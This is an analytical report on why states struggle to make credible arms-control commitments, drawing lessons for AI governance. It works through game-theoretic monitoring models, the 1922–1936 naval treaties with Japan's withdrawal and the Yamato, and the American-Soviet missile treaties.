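# Credible commitment in multilateral technology agreements and its lessons for AI

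## Why states struggle to make binding promises about technology

In an agreement to restrain a technology, states accept limits on something they could otherwise build or use. Governments have made such agreements about battleships, ballistic missiles, enriched uranium, nerve agents and the refrigerants that thin the ozone layer, and in recent years officials and researchers have proposed them for the most capable AI systems. Arming is expensive, and much of the advantage cancels out when every side does it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) puts the world's military spending in 2016 at about 2.2% of global output. An agreed limit could save money and leave the balance of power roughly where an arms race would have left it, yet such limits have been rare.

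Much of the difficulty lies in making promises that rivals will believe. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States might reassure its rivals about powerful AI, defines a commitment as a pledge to do, or not to do, something in the future. The pledge is credible if adversaries believe that the state will keep it. A state has a commitment problem when it cannot credibly promise to do something that it may later have reason not to do, even though all sides would gain if they could trust the promise.

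### The commitment problem

The modern analysis began with the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that because fighting destroys lives and resources, both sides would do better to adopt whatever division of territory or influence a war would produce without fighting it. Under broad conditions, then, there is some bargain that both prefer to war, and Fearon asked why states fail to reach it. Coe and Vaynman asked the same question about arming, namely why two states would pay for an arms race if they could agree on the outcome it would bring.

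Fearon illustrates the commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back without risk to himself, but prefers mutual peace to an open gunfight. They could agree to leave each other alone, but without a sheriff to enforce the agreement, neither can trust the other to keep it. Repeated dealings often sustain cooperation because a partner who is cheated can retaliate later. This doesn't help the gunslingers, because the one who trusts wrongly may be killed and unable to retaliate.

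Nothing in this story depends on misunderstanding. The gunslingers know each other's wishes perfectly, and that separates their trouble from ignorance of the other side's strength, which Fearon treated as a distinct cause of war. His example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. The Japanese chief of staff gave his side even odds, on the strength of better intelligence and a better knowledge of his own reformed army. Had the Russians shared that estimate they might have conceded more over Korea and Manchuria. But Japan could not simply announce that its army was good, because any state would say so, and explaining how it planned to win would have helped Russia to stop it. (The same awkwardness, that proof can arm the person who receives it, returns below in the theory of inspections.)

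States may also fail to reach agreements because their aims conflict. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing order while its rivals want to upset it. If that is right, better inspections would not help. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, makes the milder claim that both sides must be open to an agreement before the question of enforcement arises, and he saw little sign of that openness among today's great powers. In his view, leaders had not felt the consequences of failing to agree, as they had after the Cuban missile crisis. They also feared that if they looked eager, the other side would demand concessions in an unrelated dispute in return for signing.

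If Fearon is right, Trachtenberg's conclusion is too strong. Opposed aims affect the terms of a bargain, but a bargain is still possible as long as both sides lose something by competing. Whether the obstacle is distrust or opposed aims matters in practice, because inspectors can do a good deal to reassure a state that would sign if it could be sure of the other side, but very little to persuade one that does not want the limit at all.

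A conflict of interest usually becomes a commitment problem because power is about to shift. Fearon's model of preventive war shows how small the shift can be. Suppose a rising state has a 40% chance of winning a war this year and a 50% chance from next year on, and both sides value next year at 90% of this one. The declining state then does better to attack now, unless the war would cost it about half of everything at stake in all the years to come. The rising state would gladly promise not to demand more next year, but the promise isn't credible because by then it will be strong enough to demand more and its rival will be too weak to refuse. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will later have to accept, not necessarily a later attack. Powell (2006) found the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power, behind all three kinds of commitment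 problem that Fearon had described. New technology can produce such a shift.

### Why a signature does not settle it

Within a country, people solve commitment problems with contracts, because courts can enforce them. No court can enforce an agreement against a great power. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto measures against themselves, and nobody else has the means to compel them. An agreement among such states has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party must prefer to keep it because of how the others would respond to a violation.

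States can still improve the prospects of cooperation without a central authority. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, describes strategies for doing so and examines payoffs, among other factors. Scott and Stephan, in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, warn against too much outside enforcement, because studies of private contracts give some evidence that coercive penalties crowd out the parties' own reasons for keeping their word. That evidence comes from individuals, so it applies to nuclear powers only by analogy.

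A second weakness is that a treaty binds a state, but the people who run the state change. In formal models of bargaining, each state usually has a fixed "type", a set of hidden characteristics such as how aggressive it is. Patell and Guest point out that a real government's type changes, because elections and coups replace leaders and because leaders change their minds, perhaps most of all when they could gain a new source of power. They call this the type shift problem. A rival can therefore believe a president's assurance and still discount it, because the president cannot speak for a successor. But uncertainty from leadership transitions or social unrest can also enable adversaries to reach arms control agreements, according to Stanford FSI's summary of Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

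A withdrawal clause sets out how a party may lawfully leave a treaty and how much notice it must give. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) notes that most international treaties have one. Where a treaty has no such clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties presumes that a party may not withdraw, unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. *Exiting Treaties* (2005) calls withdrawal clauses "pervasive", but legal scholars long gave little attention to treaty exit.

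Helfer (2011), in *Terminating Treaties*, explains exit clauses as tools for managing risk, although they seem at odds with making a promise credible. A government that does not know how a technology or a rival will develop may sign a limit only if it can leave later, so the clause may attract members but make their commitments less permanent. It also encourages dissatisfied parties to withdraw openly instead of cheating in secret, and notice of withdrawal gives the others some time to respond. For a great power, the clause probably removes little constraint, since nobody could have forced it to stay in the treaty anyway.

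Schmidt argues that withdrawing from a treaty damages a state's relations with the remaining members, who then ratify fewer agreements with it. The evidence comes from a data set of all treaties registered with the United Nations and from France's exit from NATO's Status of Forces Agreement. The prospect of this damage can keep a wavering state in an ordinary treaty, but it is unlikely to stop a state from leaving if it thinks it can get a decisive weapon.

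### What technology adds

Most of this applies to any treaty, but technology makes matters worse in several ways, beginning with civilian use. Almost all technology has both peaceful and military applications. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that every modern arms control deal has limited something with at least some civil use, so dual use alone does not prevent agreement. It matters more how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart. A battleship is easy to distinguish from a cargo vessel, but many military drones look just like commercial ones. Where the two look alike, a state can cheat without hiding the equipment. Conversion speed also matters, because if a civilian plant can switch to military work in weeks, observers have only weeks to notice.

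Uncertainty about a technology's value also makes states less willing to limit it. States are reluctant to give up something that may decide the next war or transform the economy, and investing in it is a sensible hedge. Vaynman and Volpe are not fully persuaded that this explains failed arms control, because states can write flexible agreements and have also failed to limit weapons that everyone understood well. Their objection is strong, but uncertainty still makes commitment harder because the temptation to break a promise can grow after the promise is made. A state that agrees to limit a technology of little apparent value may find ten years later that the technology gives it a decisive capability.

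AI poses a further complication because private companies do most of the development. A government that promises to build fewer warships has only itself to restrain, since its navy orders them, but one that promises restraint in AI must be able to restrain firms, and its rivals must believe that it can. Patell and Guest argue that the distinction between company and state matters less than it seems, since the American government can buy what the companies make and may develop closer ties with them. Rivals may also assume a close link where none exists. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw the success of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an expression of American state power.

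The most serious difficulty is the possibility of a lead that other states can never close. A country that falls behind in tanks can build more, but Patell and Guest describe how an early lead in AI might compound. Some writers expect this to end in lasting dominance, which Patell and Guest treat as speculative. The belief alone still makes agreements harder to reach, because a state that holds it may fear that it would never get the chance to retaliate if another state cheated. Patell and Guest add that present-day penalties may look trivial to a state that expects to be far richer and stronger after breaking the agreement.

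### Transparency, sanctions and reciprocity

States have three main devices for making a promise self-enforcing. Transparency measures, such as satellites, declarations and inspections, let one party learn whether another is complying. Sanctions penalize states for breaking an agreement or staying outside it. Reciprocity makes one party's restraint depend on the other's, so a breach ends the restraint of both.

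In a simple example, two states face each other for ten years. Each earns 3 in a year when both show restraint and 1 in a year when both race. If one cheats while the other holds back, the cheater earns 6 and the other earns 0. Cheating earns more than restraint in any single year, so a bare promise is not credible.

With reciprocity, the victim starts to race once it discovers the cheating. The threat is believable because racing earns the victim 1 a year and continued patience earns it 0. A state that cheats from the start and goes undiscovered for n years collects 6 in each of those years and 1 in each of the remaining 10 − n, for a total of 10 + 5n. That comes to 25 if the cheating is discovered after three years and 35 if it is discovered after five, compared with 30 for keeping the agreement all ten years. Detection therefore deters cheating if it comes in less than four years, the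 point at which the two totals are equal.

Transparency reduces n, the number of years a cheat can expect to go undetected. Better satellites or more inspectors help, and they need not be perfect as long as they detect cheating in less than four years. Reciprocity determines what happens after discovery. If the victim protested but continued its restraint, the cheat would earn 6 a year for all ten years, 60 in total, and no amount of monitoring would deter it. Sanctions add an external penalty. A one-off penalty of 5 lowers the cheat's total to 5 + 5n and extends the deadline for detection from four years to five. Sanctions matter most where reciprocity is weak, for instance where the injured party has no weapons programme of its own to restart.

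Suppose next that two years of undetected work bring a permanent lead. After that point, the victim can no longer pull the cheat's earnings down to 1, however hard it races. The deadline for detection falls from four years to two, and a monitoring system that would have been ample for battleships no longer deters cheating. In practice the deadline is even shorter, because discovery and response must both fit within the response window, which is the time from the start of a breach until a response can no longer restore the victim's position. If the victim needs a year to get its own programme going, it must find the cheating within one year. The window can also shrink. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two AI powers whose response window gets shorter while a pause in development lasts.

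The example is flawed because it has a fixed end. In the tenth year a state can cheat and earn 6 instead of 3 without being punished in an eleventh, so complying for nine years and cheating in the last brings 33. If both sides foresee this, restraint in the ninth year protects no future cooperation, so they will cheat then too, and by the same reasoning in every earlier year. Theorists avoid this unravelling by assuming that the relationship has no known end and that the parties care only somewhat less about later years than about earlier ones. Coe and Vaynman build their model this way.

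### How much monitoring a deal needs

In the model, state A monitors state B, which might arm. (Coe and Vaynman show that similar results hold when both states can monitor and arm.) In each period they divide a disputed benefit worth 1. A can make B an offer or take costly action against it, such as attacking or building up its own arms. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, accepts or rejects the offer, and then chooses whether to invest in arming. If the investment fails, B can try again the next period. If it succeeds, both states know at once, and B can extract better terms from then on. Until then, A depends on an imperfect signal of whether B is investing, which sometimes misses an investment but never gives a false alarm.

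Without a deal, B arms whenever the expected gain exceeds the cost, and it keeps its territory closed. Coe and Vaynman show in their appendix that B stays closed because openness would weaken its position in a conflict. B isn't trying to hide its decision to arm, since A already knows about it.

A deal offers B a more generous share in return for not arming. If A catches B cheating, or B succeeds in arming, the generosity ends and both fall back on the costly relationship they would have had anyway. The deal can survive if

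δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

where the symbols have these meanings:

- δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that both sides put on the next period relative to the present one. At 0.9, a benefit next year counts for nine-tenths of the same benefit now.
- λ is the chance that one period of investment gives B the new weapon.
- τ is the chance that A detects an investment which has not yet succeeded.
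- S is the surplus from the deal, meaning everything the two sides would have under it minus what they would have between them if it collapsed.
- k is what one period of investment costs B.
- W is what B can expect once it is newly armed, and V is what it can expect if A catches it and ends the deal.

The right side is B's temptation to arm. B pays k to try, and with probability λ it succeeds and gains W instead of V, discounted by δ because the gain arrives one period later. The left side is the deterrent. S, the whole surplus from the deal, is the most A can offer B for complying, because A would prefer no deal to giving up more. B loses that reward only if A learns of the breach, which happens when arming succeeds and becomes visible, with probability λ, or when it fails and A detects it anyway, with probability τ(1−λ).

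Some invented numbers show which terms matter. Take δ = 0.9 and k = 0.1 throughout.

| Chance that arming succeeds in a period (λ) | Gain from arming (W − V) | Surplus from the deal (S) | Detection probability needed (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 2 | about 5% |
| 0.3 | 4 | 2 | about 35% |
| 0.1 | 8 | 2 | about 27% |
| 0.3 | 4 | 3 | about 9% |

In the first row, the temptation is 0.26 and the deterrent is 0.18 + 1.62τ, so A needs to catch only one failed attempt in twenty. Raising λ to 0.3 makes a breakout, the rush from compliance to the forbidden capability, more likely to finish before anyone notices it. The temptation rises to 0.98 and the deterrent becomes 0.54 + 1.26τ, so A must catch about one failed attempt in three. The third row doubles the prize, which also increases the monitoring needed. Coe and Vaynman illustrate this effect by noting that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons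 needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, since a few hidden warheads change much less under the higher limit. The last row makes the deal more valuable, so most of the extra monitoring becomes unnecessary.

These figures come from changing one term at a time, which is a simplification because S and V also depend on how quickly and cheaply B can arm. They show only the direction and rough size of each effect.

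### How much monitoring a deal can bear

If openness had no drawback, B could admit inspectors until τ was high enough, and Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal would then always be possible, however large the temptation to cheat and however slow A's response. With perfect monitoring, B would gain nothing by cheating compared with having no deal, because A would see B arm and respond exactly as it would have without one. Both would also save the cost of the race for as long as the deal lasted. The result assumes that A loses no ground by holding back, so it is less reassuring where restraint weakens A's capacity to respond.

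Monitoring that proves compliance can also reveal secrets that help a rival, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns where its gates, fuel and radar are, and a report on one factory supports guesses about the next. This trade-off limits how high τ can go, partly because B is uncomfortable revealing so much and partly because attacking or outbuilding B becomes more attractive to A as A learns more. If A learns enough, it would rather exploit that knowledge than keep the bargain. A cannot credibly promise otherwise, so inspections meant to solve B's commitment problem create one for A.

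In the model the ceiling comes from a second condition:

1 + δWₐ − k + δ[λW + (1−λ)V] ≤ 1/(1−δ)

Here Wₐ is what A could expect from a conflict with B while B is open to inspection, and V is what B can expect if it shuts the inspectors out, tries to arm and fails. The right side is the total benefit the two states can divide, now and later, which is 10 when δ is 0.9. The left side combines what A could get by attacking B while it is open to inspection with what B could get by expelling the inspectors and then arming. If the left side exceeds the right, no division of the benefits keeps both states in the deal.

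For the first two rows of the table, we can suppose that without a deal A would have 5 and B would have 3, so that a newly armed B has 7. When λ is 0.1, the condition holds as long as openness raises A's prospects in a conflict to no more than about 6.7. When λ is 0.3, the limit is about 5.9. Faster arming increases the monitoring A needs and reduces how much useful intelligence can be given away before the deal fails.

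For an open deal, the lower limit has the same form as before, adjusted because A might now punish B while the inspectors are still inside. Any level of openness between the two limits will support an agreement. If the lower limit is above the upper, no such level exists, and no treaty text can fix that, even if both sides sincerely want an agreement. Suppose A needs a 35% chance of catching each attempt to deter B, but inspections giving more than a 20% chance would reveal enough to make an attack worthwhile for A. At 15% B would cheat, at 40% A would attack, and at 25% neither would keep its promise.

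The gap between how much inspection an agreement needs and how much a state can safely allow depends partly on what is being limited and what else is in the building. Small items that look like ordinary goods and can be made quickly at many sites require intrusive searches. Civilian firms in a country with a free press can admit inspectors at little risk, because outsiders already know most of what they would see. A closed state whose army runs the relevant plants reveals far more with each visit. Some deals avoid the problem because one side can see enough from outside without the other's cooperation. Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq's weapons programmes after 1990, the great powers between the world wars and the Cold War rivals, and find the trade-off in all three cases. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues that a race to superintelligence would be self-defeating, applies the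 same reasoning to AI and concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

Vaynman and Volpe expressed the two limits as properties of a technology. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian use, which determines how much monitoring a deal needs. The second, which they call integration, is how widely armed forces and industry use the technology. It determines how much harm the monitoring does, because inspecting a widely used technology exposes much else to the inspector. They classified 24 technologies on both measures, some of them in more than one period. States reached almost no agreements on the five where military use was hard to distinguish and integration was high: drones, cyber weapons, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, and space systems since 1970. The one exception, the ban on biological weapons, had serious verification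 problems. This evidence supports the theory but doesn't prove it, because the group has only five cases and Vaynman and Volpe classified the technologies themselves.

A ban on anti-satellite weapons was hard to verify because some spacecraft built for other purposes could also attack satellites, and inspecting them could reveal sensitive information. The United States and the Soviet Union tried to restrict these weapons in 1978–79, in 1981–82 and again in 1987–89, and failed each time. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in the list of banned systems. The Americans replied that the shuttle would never serve as a weapon, but could not find a way to let the Soviets check. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive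 ban, because some systems built for other missions were inherently capable of attacking satellites. Inspections might in principle have distinguished these systems from weapons, but the administration judged the risk of revealing information about American satellites unacceptable.

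## The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936

Battleships raised far fewer of these difficulties, and states limited them half a century earlier. After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan all faced the cost of a new race in big-gun ships. Britain had heavy war debts, and many in the American government thought defence spending took money from business, according to Hall's *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (1982). Japan had less to spend than either. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Japan's navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, saw that a limit could favour Japan because the Americans would have to cut their fleet too.

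### What the five powers agreed at Washington

The three governments signed a treaty with France and Italy on 6 February 1922. The text is in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), part of the American government's documentary series. The treaty mainly concerns capital ships, which it defines as warships, other than aircraft carriers, that displace more than 10,000 tons or carry a gun with a bore wider than 8 inches. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun with a bore wider than 16 inches. Each power also accepted ceilings on its total tonnage.

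| Power | Capital ships it could keep at first | Ceiling on capital ships (tons) | Ceiling on aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 22 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The capital-ship ceilings gave America, Britain and Japan a ratio of 5:5:3. Nobody had derived this ratio from what each navy needed. Hall reports that Arthur Balfour, who led the British delegation, called it "a practical principle of easy application".

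The 1922 treaty required America, Britain and Japan to dispose of nearly all their capital ships beyond those it let them keep, including ships still under construction. They had to strip these ships of guns, ammunition and fire-control gear within six months of the treaty's entry into force, and sink them or break them up within eighteen months, though each country could keep one as a target. Hall puts the total at seventy ships. With a few named exceptions, nobody could lay down a new capital ship until November 1931. Scrapping made the promise to limit fleets easier to believe, because a government that changed its mind would need years to replace what it had destroyed.

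In Article XIX, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed not to build or enlarge fortifications or naval bases on most of their Pacific islands. The ban covered the Philippines, Guam, Hong Kong, Formosa and Japan's outlying islands, but not Hawaii or Singapore. A fleet weakens as it moves away from its docks and fuel, so three Japanese battleships near home could hold off five American ones that had steamed from Hawaii, about 4,000 miles away. A large American base in the Philippines would have left Japan exposed at the same ratio. That ratio also left Japan too weak to carry a war to the American coast. Each side could therefore tolerate some doubt about the other's compliance, because a few extra ships would not have let either win a war in the other's home waters.

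Hall calls the 5:3 ratio "a disastrous mistake" because the ban on bases left Britain and America unable to protect their interests in China. When Japan began to carve out its own sphere of influence there in 1931, neither could do much about it. The arrangement made the homelands safer but the territory between them less safe, because the nearest navy had the advantage there.

### Why battleships needed no inspectors

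The treaty required each power to tell the others when it authorized a replacement ship, when it laid the keel and how large the ship would be, but it gave nobody a right to check. Coe and Vaynman show that British, American and French officials thought inspectors unnecessary. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and naval attachés, spies and newspapers could follow the work. French officials doubted that anyone could lay a keel "without the world knowing it". In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, a year of cheating had little chance of producing a finished ship, and outsiders had a good chance of noticing the attempt.

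Observers could count ships much more reliably than they could judge their tonnage. The Admiralty, which ran the British navy, conceded that espionage would miss a small excess in tonnage, but thought this hardly mattered because a large excess would be noticeable.

The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. Conscription allowed an army to expand quickly, and a factory that made commercial aircraft could soon switch to military ones. Only inspectors could have detected such changes. They had already done so in Germany, where the Allies supervised disarmament after the war. Even the French, who wanted to be strict, admitted that this supervision had worked, and they insisted on similar inspections in any wider agreement.

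Britain refused to accept inspections. Its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and the Admiralty considered this acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. Britain had also promised under the Treaty of Locarno to defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared that inspections would show the French how little Britain could do to keep that promise. The transparency-security trade-off usually concerns what an enemy might learn, but Britain also worried about what a friendly country would learn. The Americans did not want Japanese inspectors to see the defences of the Philippines.

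The contrast is good evidence for Coe and Vaynman's theory, because the same powers in the same years agreed on the weapons they could monitor from outside and failed to agree on the rest. But easier monitoring probably explains only part of the difference, since the politics differed too. Limiting land forces raised the question of how to control Germany, which Hall regards as the central strategic problem of Europe, whereas the naval powers had few serious disputes in the 1920s.

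### The race moves to other ships

The Washington treaty set no total for cruisers, destroyers or submarines. It only limited each warship below the capital class to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Designers treated the maximum as a target and produced the "Washington cruiser", which was as powerful as a ship could be without counting as a capital ship. The treaty also favored aircraft carriers, which were the only ships over 10,000 tons that naval architects could design during the battleship holiday. Each power could also complete two hulls due to be scrapped as carriers of up to 33,000 tons.

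A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to extend the limits to smaller classes of warship, though *Peace and Disarmament*, a history of the conference, argues that it helped prepare the agreement reached three years later. According to Hall, Britain and America were on the brink of a cruiser race by 1929.

The treaties still brought gains despite the substitution. Coe and Vaynman find that the powers spent less on large warships for over a decade, even as other kinds of arming continued. Technical change in capital ships also slowed. Hall judges that a capital ship launched in 1937 was not radically different from one completed fifteen years earlier, and that this was true of no comparable period of peace in the previous century. The cruisers were of little use in the Second World War, because navies fought few of the gunnery duels the cruisers were designed for. Hall considers aviation, radar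 and anti-submarine methods the most important naval advances of the period, and the limits on ships and guns did little to hold these back.

### Escalator clauses and exchanged plans

The London treaty of April 1930 (*International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, text on NavWeaps) closed much of the gap. It extended the battleship holiday to the end of 1936 and removed nine more old capital ships from the three largest fleets. It also set tonnage limits for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan was allowed 60% of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70% in light cruisers and destroyers, and equal tonnage in submarines, or just under 70% overall.

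France and Italy did not accept these totals, because France would not concede equality to Italy. Britain was therefore promising restraint to America and Japan while two of its neighbours could build as many cruisers and submarines as they liked. Article 21, the escalator clause, let a party exceed its total if new construction by an outsider materially affected its security. That party had to tell the other two how much extra tonnage it needed and why, but it did not need their consent, and each of them could then make a proportionate increase.

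Such a clause makes it safer to sign a treaty that some rivals have not joined, since a party can respond to an outsider's buildup without leaving the treaty. It also discourages careless use, because any increase by one party entitles the others to an increase as well. Hall notes that Britain did not invoke the clause as the French and Italian fleets grew, because it feared upsetting its naval balance with America and Japan.

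Article 21 was weak because each party judged its own case. In December 1936 Japan wanted to keep more submarines than the treaty allowed, and Britain was invoking the article to keep four old cruisers. American officials suggested that Japan invoke it too. *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman* records that Japan cited the needs of national defence "in the present international situation", without mentioning the ships of any country outside the treaty. The Americans replied that Japan was the sole judge of its own security, provided that it used Article 21. They wanted Japan to follow the treaty's procedure even though the treaty had only two weeks left.

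In March 1936, America, Britain and France signed another London treaty, the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (reproduced on NavWeaps). It dropped the limits on total fleet size and relied on limits for individual ships and on early disclosure. Each party had to send the others its building programme every year and report a ship's displacement, dimensions, speed and guns at least four months before laying the keel. Any important change to the design restarted the four months. The earlier treaties had required notice only after a navy had laid the keel.

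The treaty allowed for the likelihood that Japan would stay out. Its 14-inch limit on battleship guns would rise to 16 inches if any Washington signatory failed to accept it by April 1937. If a country outside the treaty built ships above the limits, any party could also exceed them after three months of consultation.

Hall counts this treaty a failure because it forbade only what the signatories would not or could not have done anyway. His judgment of the limits seems right. He gives more credit to a related agreement between Britain and Germany, which set a size for the German navy that the British knew and did not fear. Hall thinks that without this agreement, Britain might have built battleships with money it needed for aircraft in 1940. If so, information about a rival's plans had some value even where the limits restrained nobody.

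### Japan's exit and the Yamato

Japan built up to its limits throughout and sometimes exceeded them. Its navy declared the heavy cruisers of the *Nachi* and *Atago* classes at 10,000 tons each, but Hall reports that they displaced some 3,000 tons more. The total excess for the eight ships was roughly 24,000 tons, less than one battleship. The Admiralty had been right that hidden overruns would be small compared with the whole fleet. Japan's building programmes of 1931 and 1934 had larger consequences, because they included many ships that the navy planned to complete in 1937, immediately after the limits were due to end.

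By then Japan's leadership had changed. Many Japanese officers had resented the lower ratio since 1922, and the 1930 treaty set off a constitutional crisis. In Hall's account, the civilian government lost control of the navy, and a militarist cabinet took power in 1932. This is an example of the type shift problem, because the commitment Kato made for Japan in 1922 could not bind the men who later replaced his generation.

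Japan left the Washington treaty through its withdrawal clause. Under Article XXIII, the treaty could not end before 31 December 1936, and a party that wanted it to end then had to give two years' notice. One party's notice would end the treaty for all five, and they would have to meet within a year of it. Japan gave notice in the last days of December 1934. Saito wrote in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that his government wanted to abolish the ratios, had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, and had "no intention whatever to proceed to naval aggrandisement". In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, Hull (1934) expressed American regret but accepted that any nation could decline to renew a treaty.

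The assurance meant little. The Japan Times' *The stuff of legend* (2005) reports that Japanese designers had drawn up plans for a giant battleship, the *Yamato*, that same year in anticipation of the treaty's expiry. The Kure navy yard laid the keel on 4 November 1937, and Weapons and Warfare's *Yamato 1941 Part I* (2020) describes efforts to hide the work, including camouflage netting. Hall gives the ship's displacement as 66,000 tons, nearly twice the old limit. Yet the *Yamato* broke no treaty, because the Washington limits restricted only construction, not design, and had lapsed ten months before the keel was laid, and Japan never joined the 1936 treaty.

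Foreign governments had suspicions well before construction began. In December 1936 Grew reported that naval attachés in Tokyo thought a 50,000-ton ship possible, and that the British had word of tests with 18-inch guns (*The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, 1936). In February 1938 Britain, America and France asked Japan about its plans. Japan refused to disclose them, replying that without limits on quantity, merely exchanging information would not contribute to fair disarmament, according to a chronology on ibiblio. In a press report kept by the National Library of New Zealand, Japanese naval circles said more bluntly that a country with the weaker navy could not do without secrecy.

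The other powers treated the refusal as evidence of oversized ships. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, Hull argued that it left them no alternative but to accept the reports of such ships. A U.S. Department of State telegram records that France objected that it had not been able to confirm the reports, and warned of the consequences of breaking the limit. But on 30 June 1938, less than eight months after the keel-laying, the three governments raised the battleship limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. Hansard (1938), the record of debates in the British parliament, shows that Britain had wanted a lower figure and announced that it would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being.

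American naval intelligence had correctly inferred that Japan was building something large, but badly underestimated its size. As late as October 1942, it put the *Yamato* and its sister ship at 35,000 tons with 16-inch guns, according to NavWeaps. The guns were over 18 inches. In 1932 the Admiralty had written that there could be "no real doubt" about the size of a ship's guns. That was true of ships built openly, but the *Yamato*'s builders had taken great trouble to hide the ship.

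### Would sanctions have saved the treaties?

None of these treaties set a penalty for a breach, but adding one would probably not have prevented their failure. Japan overbuilt its cruisers, but the extra tonnage was hard to prove from outside, so a penalty would have been hard to apply. Japan's later withdrawal was lawful, so a penalty for breaches would not have covered it. The powers could in principle have agreed to punish withdrawal as well, but I doubt that Japan would have signed on those terms, since many of its officers strongly disliked even the terms it got. Britain and America also had no base from which to enforce such terms in Japanese waters.

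A more serious weakness was that Britain and the United States were slow to reciprocate Japanese building. For most of the period, they did not even build up to their limits in the smaller classes of ship. The British Treasury cited the prospect of each new conference as a reason not to order ships. Hall concludes that after 1931 the limits restrained the Western powers more than they restrained Japan. A faster response might have made leaving the treaties less attractive for Japan, although by then its leaders objected to the ratio itself.

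The evidence better supports a second reading, that the treaties worked while the parties' aims allowed it. Hall finds that the powers reached agreement in 1922 and 1930, when the signatories had no serious conflict with one another and faced no immediate outside threat, and failed to in 1935, when those conditions no longer held. Even so, the treaties did more than record what states would have done anyway. In 1922 three navies destroyed ships they had already built or begun, and in 1930 two of them stepped back from a cruiser race. States with compatible aims can still race out of distrust, and these treaties largely prevented such a race in battleships until the end of 1936.

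But the treaties also affected the aims. Hall argues that the ratio offended Japanese opinion and isolated the pro-Western leaders who had accepted it, though he does not regard the treaties as the main cause of Japan's turn against the West. A limit that one party's public finds humiliating can weaken the politicians whose promise the other parties rely on.

The withdrawal clause gave the other signatories clear warning. They knew in December 1934 that the limits would end, almost three years before work began on the *Yamato*'s hull and seven years before the ship entered service. The 1930 treaty barred America and Britain from laying down a battleship before 1937, but they could prepare designs and budgets in the meantime. Because a battleship took about four years to build, they still had time to respond when the two-year notice period ended.

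## American and Soviet missile treaties, 1972 to 2026

The missile treaties between Washington and Moscow had only two parties, but this report covers them because they are the main record of rivals accepting binding limits on a decisive technology. They left less room for error than the naval treaties. A country whose navy fell behind in the 1920s had years to catch up, but a long-range missile reaches its target in about half an hour. Each government therefore wanted to know the size of the other's force well before any crisis.

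In a 1951 report cited by Coe and Vaynman, the CIA warned that thorough inspections would leave the Soviets less room to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. The first agreements avoided inspections, and later ones allowed inspectors in under rules that limited what they could learn.

| Treaty | In force | Main limits | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement | 1972–1977 | No new silos for long-range missiles; at most 710 American and 950 Soviet launch tubes on submarines | Satellites and other remote sensors only |
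| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Short-notice inspections until 2001 (20 a year, later 15, then 10); permanent watch at one factory on each side |
| START I | 1994–2009 | 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers; 6,000 warheads | Data exchanges; up to 28 routine inspections a year |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 1,550 deployed warheads; 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not | Data exchanges; a unique identifier for every missile and bomber; up to 18 inspections a year |

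### What satellites could count

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles, and a five-year interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers. Neither side could start building new silos, so the Soviet Union kept about 1,600 and the United States 1,054.

Both agreements relied on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, used to check the other's compliance without entering its territory. Each party promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means and not to deliberately hide its forces from them. Building a new roof to conceal a missile field would have been a breach whatever was underneath, so the Americans could object without first proving what the Soviets were hiding.

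Eight years earlier, the United States had unsuccessfully proposed a similar freeze on missiles, bombers and missile defences. It wanted inspections, which the Soviet Union refused. Privately, American officials did not want them either, because Soviet inspectors might have learned how American warheads were designed. Coe and Vaynman argue that SALT I succeeded where the earlier proposal had failed because satellites had improved enough to make inspectors unnecessary. Satellites could reliably detect silos and submarines but not the missiles inside them, so the negotiators limited launchers instead of missiles.

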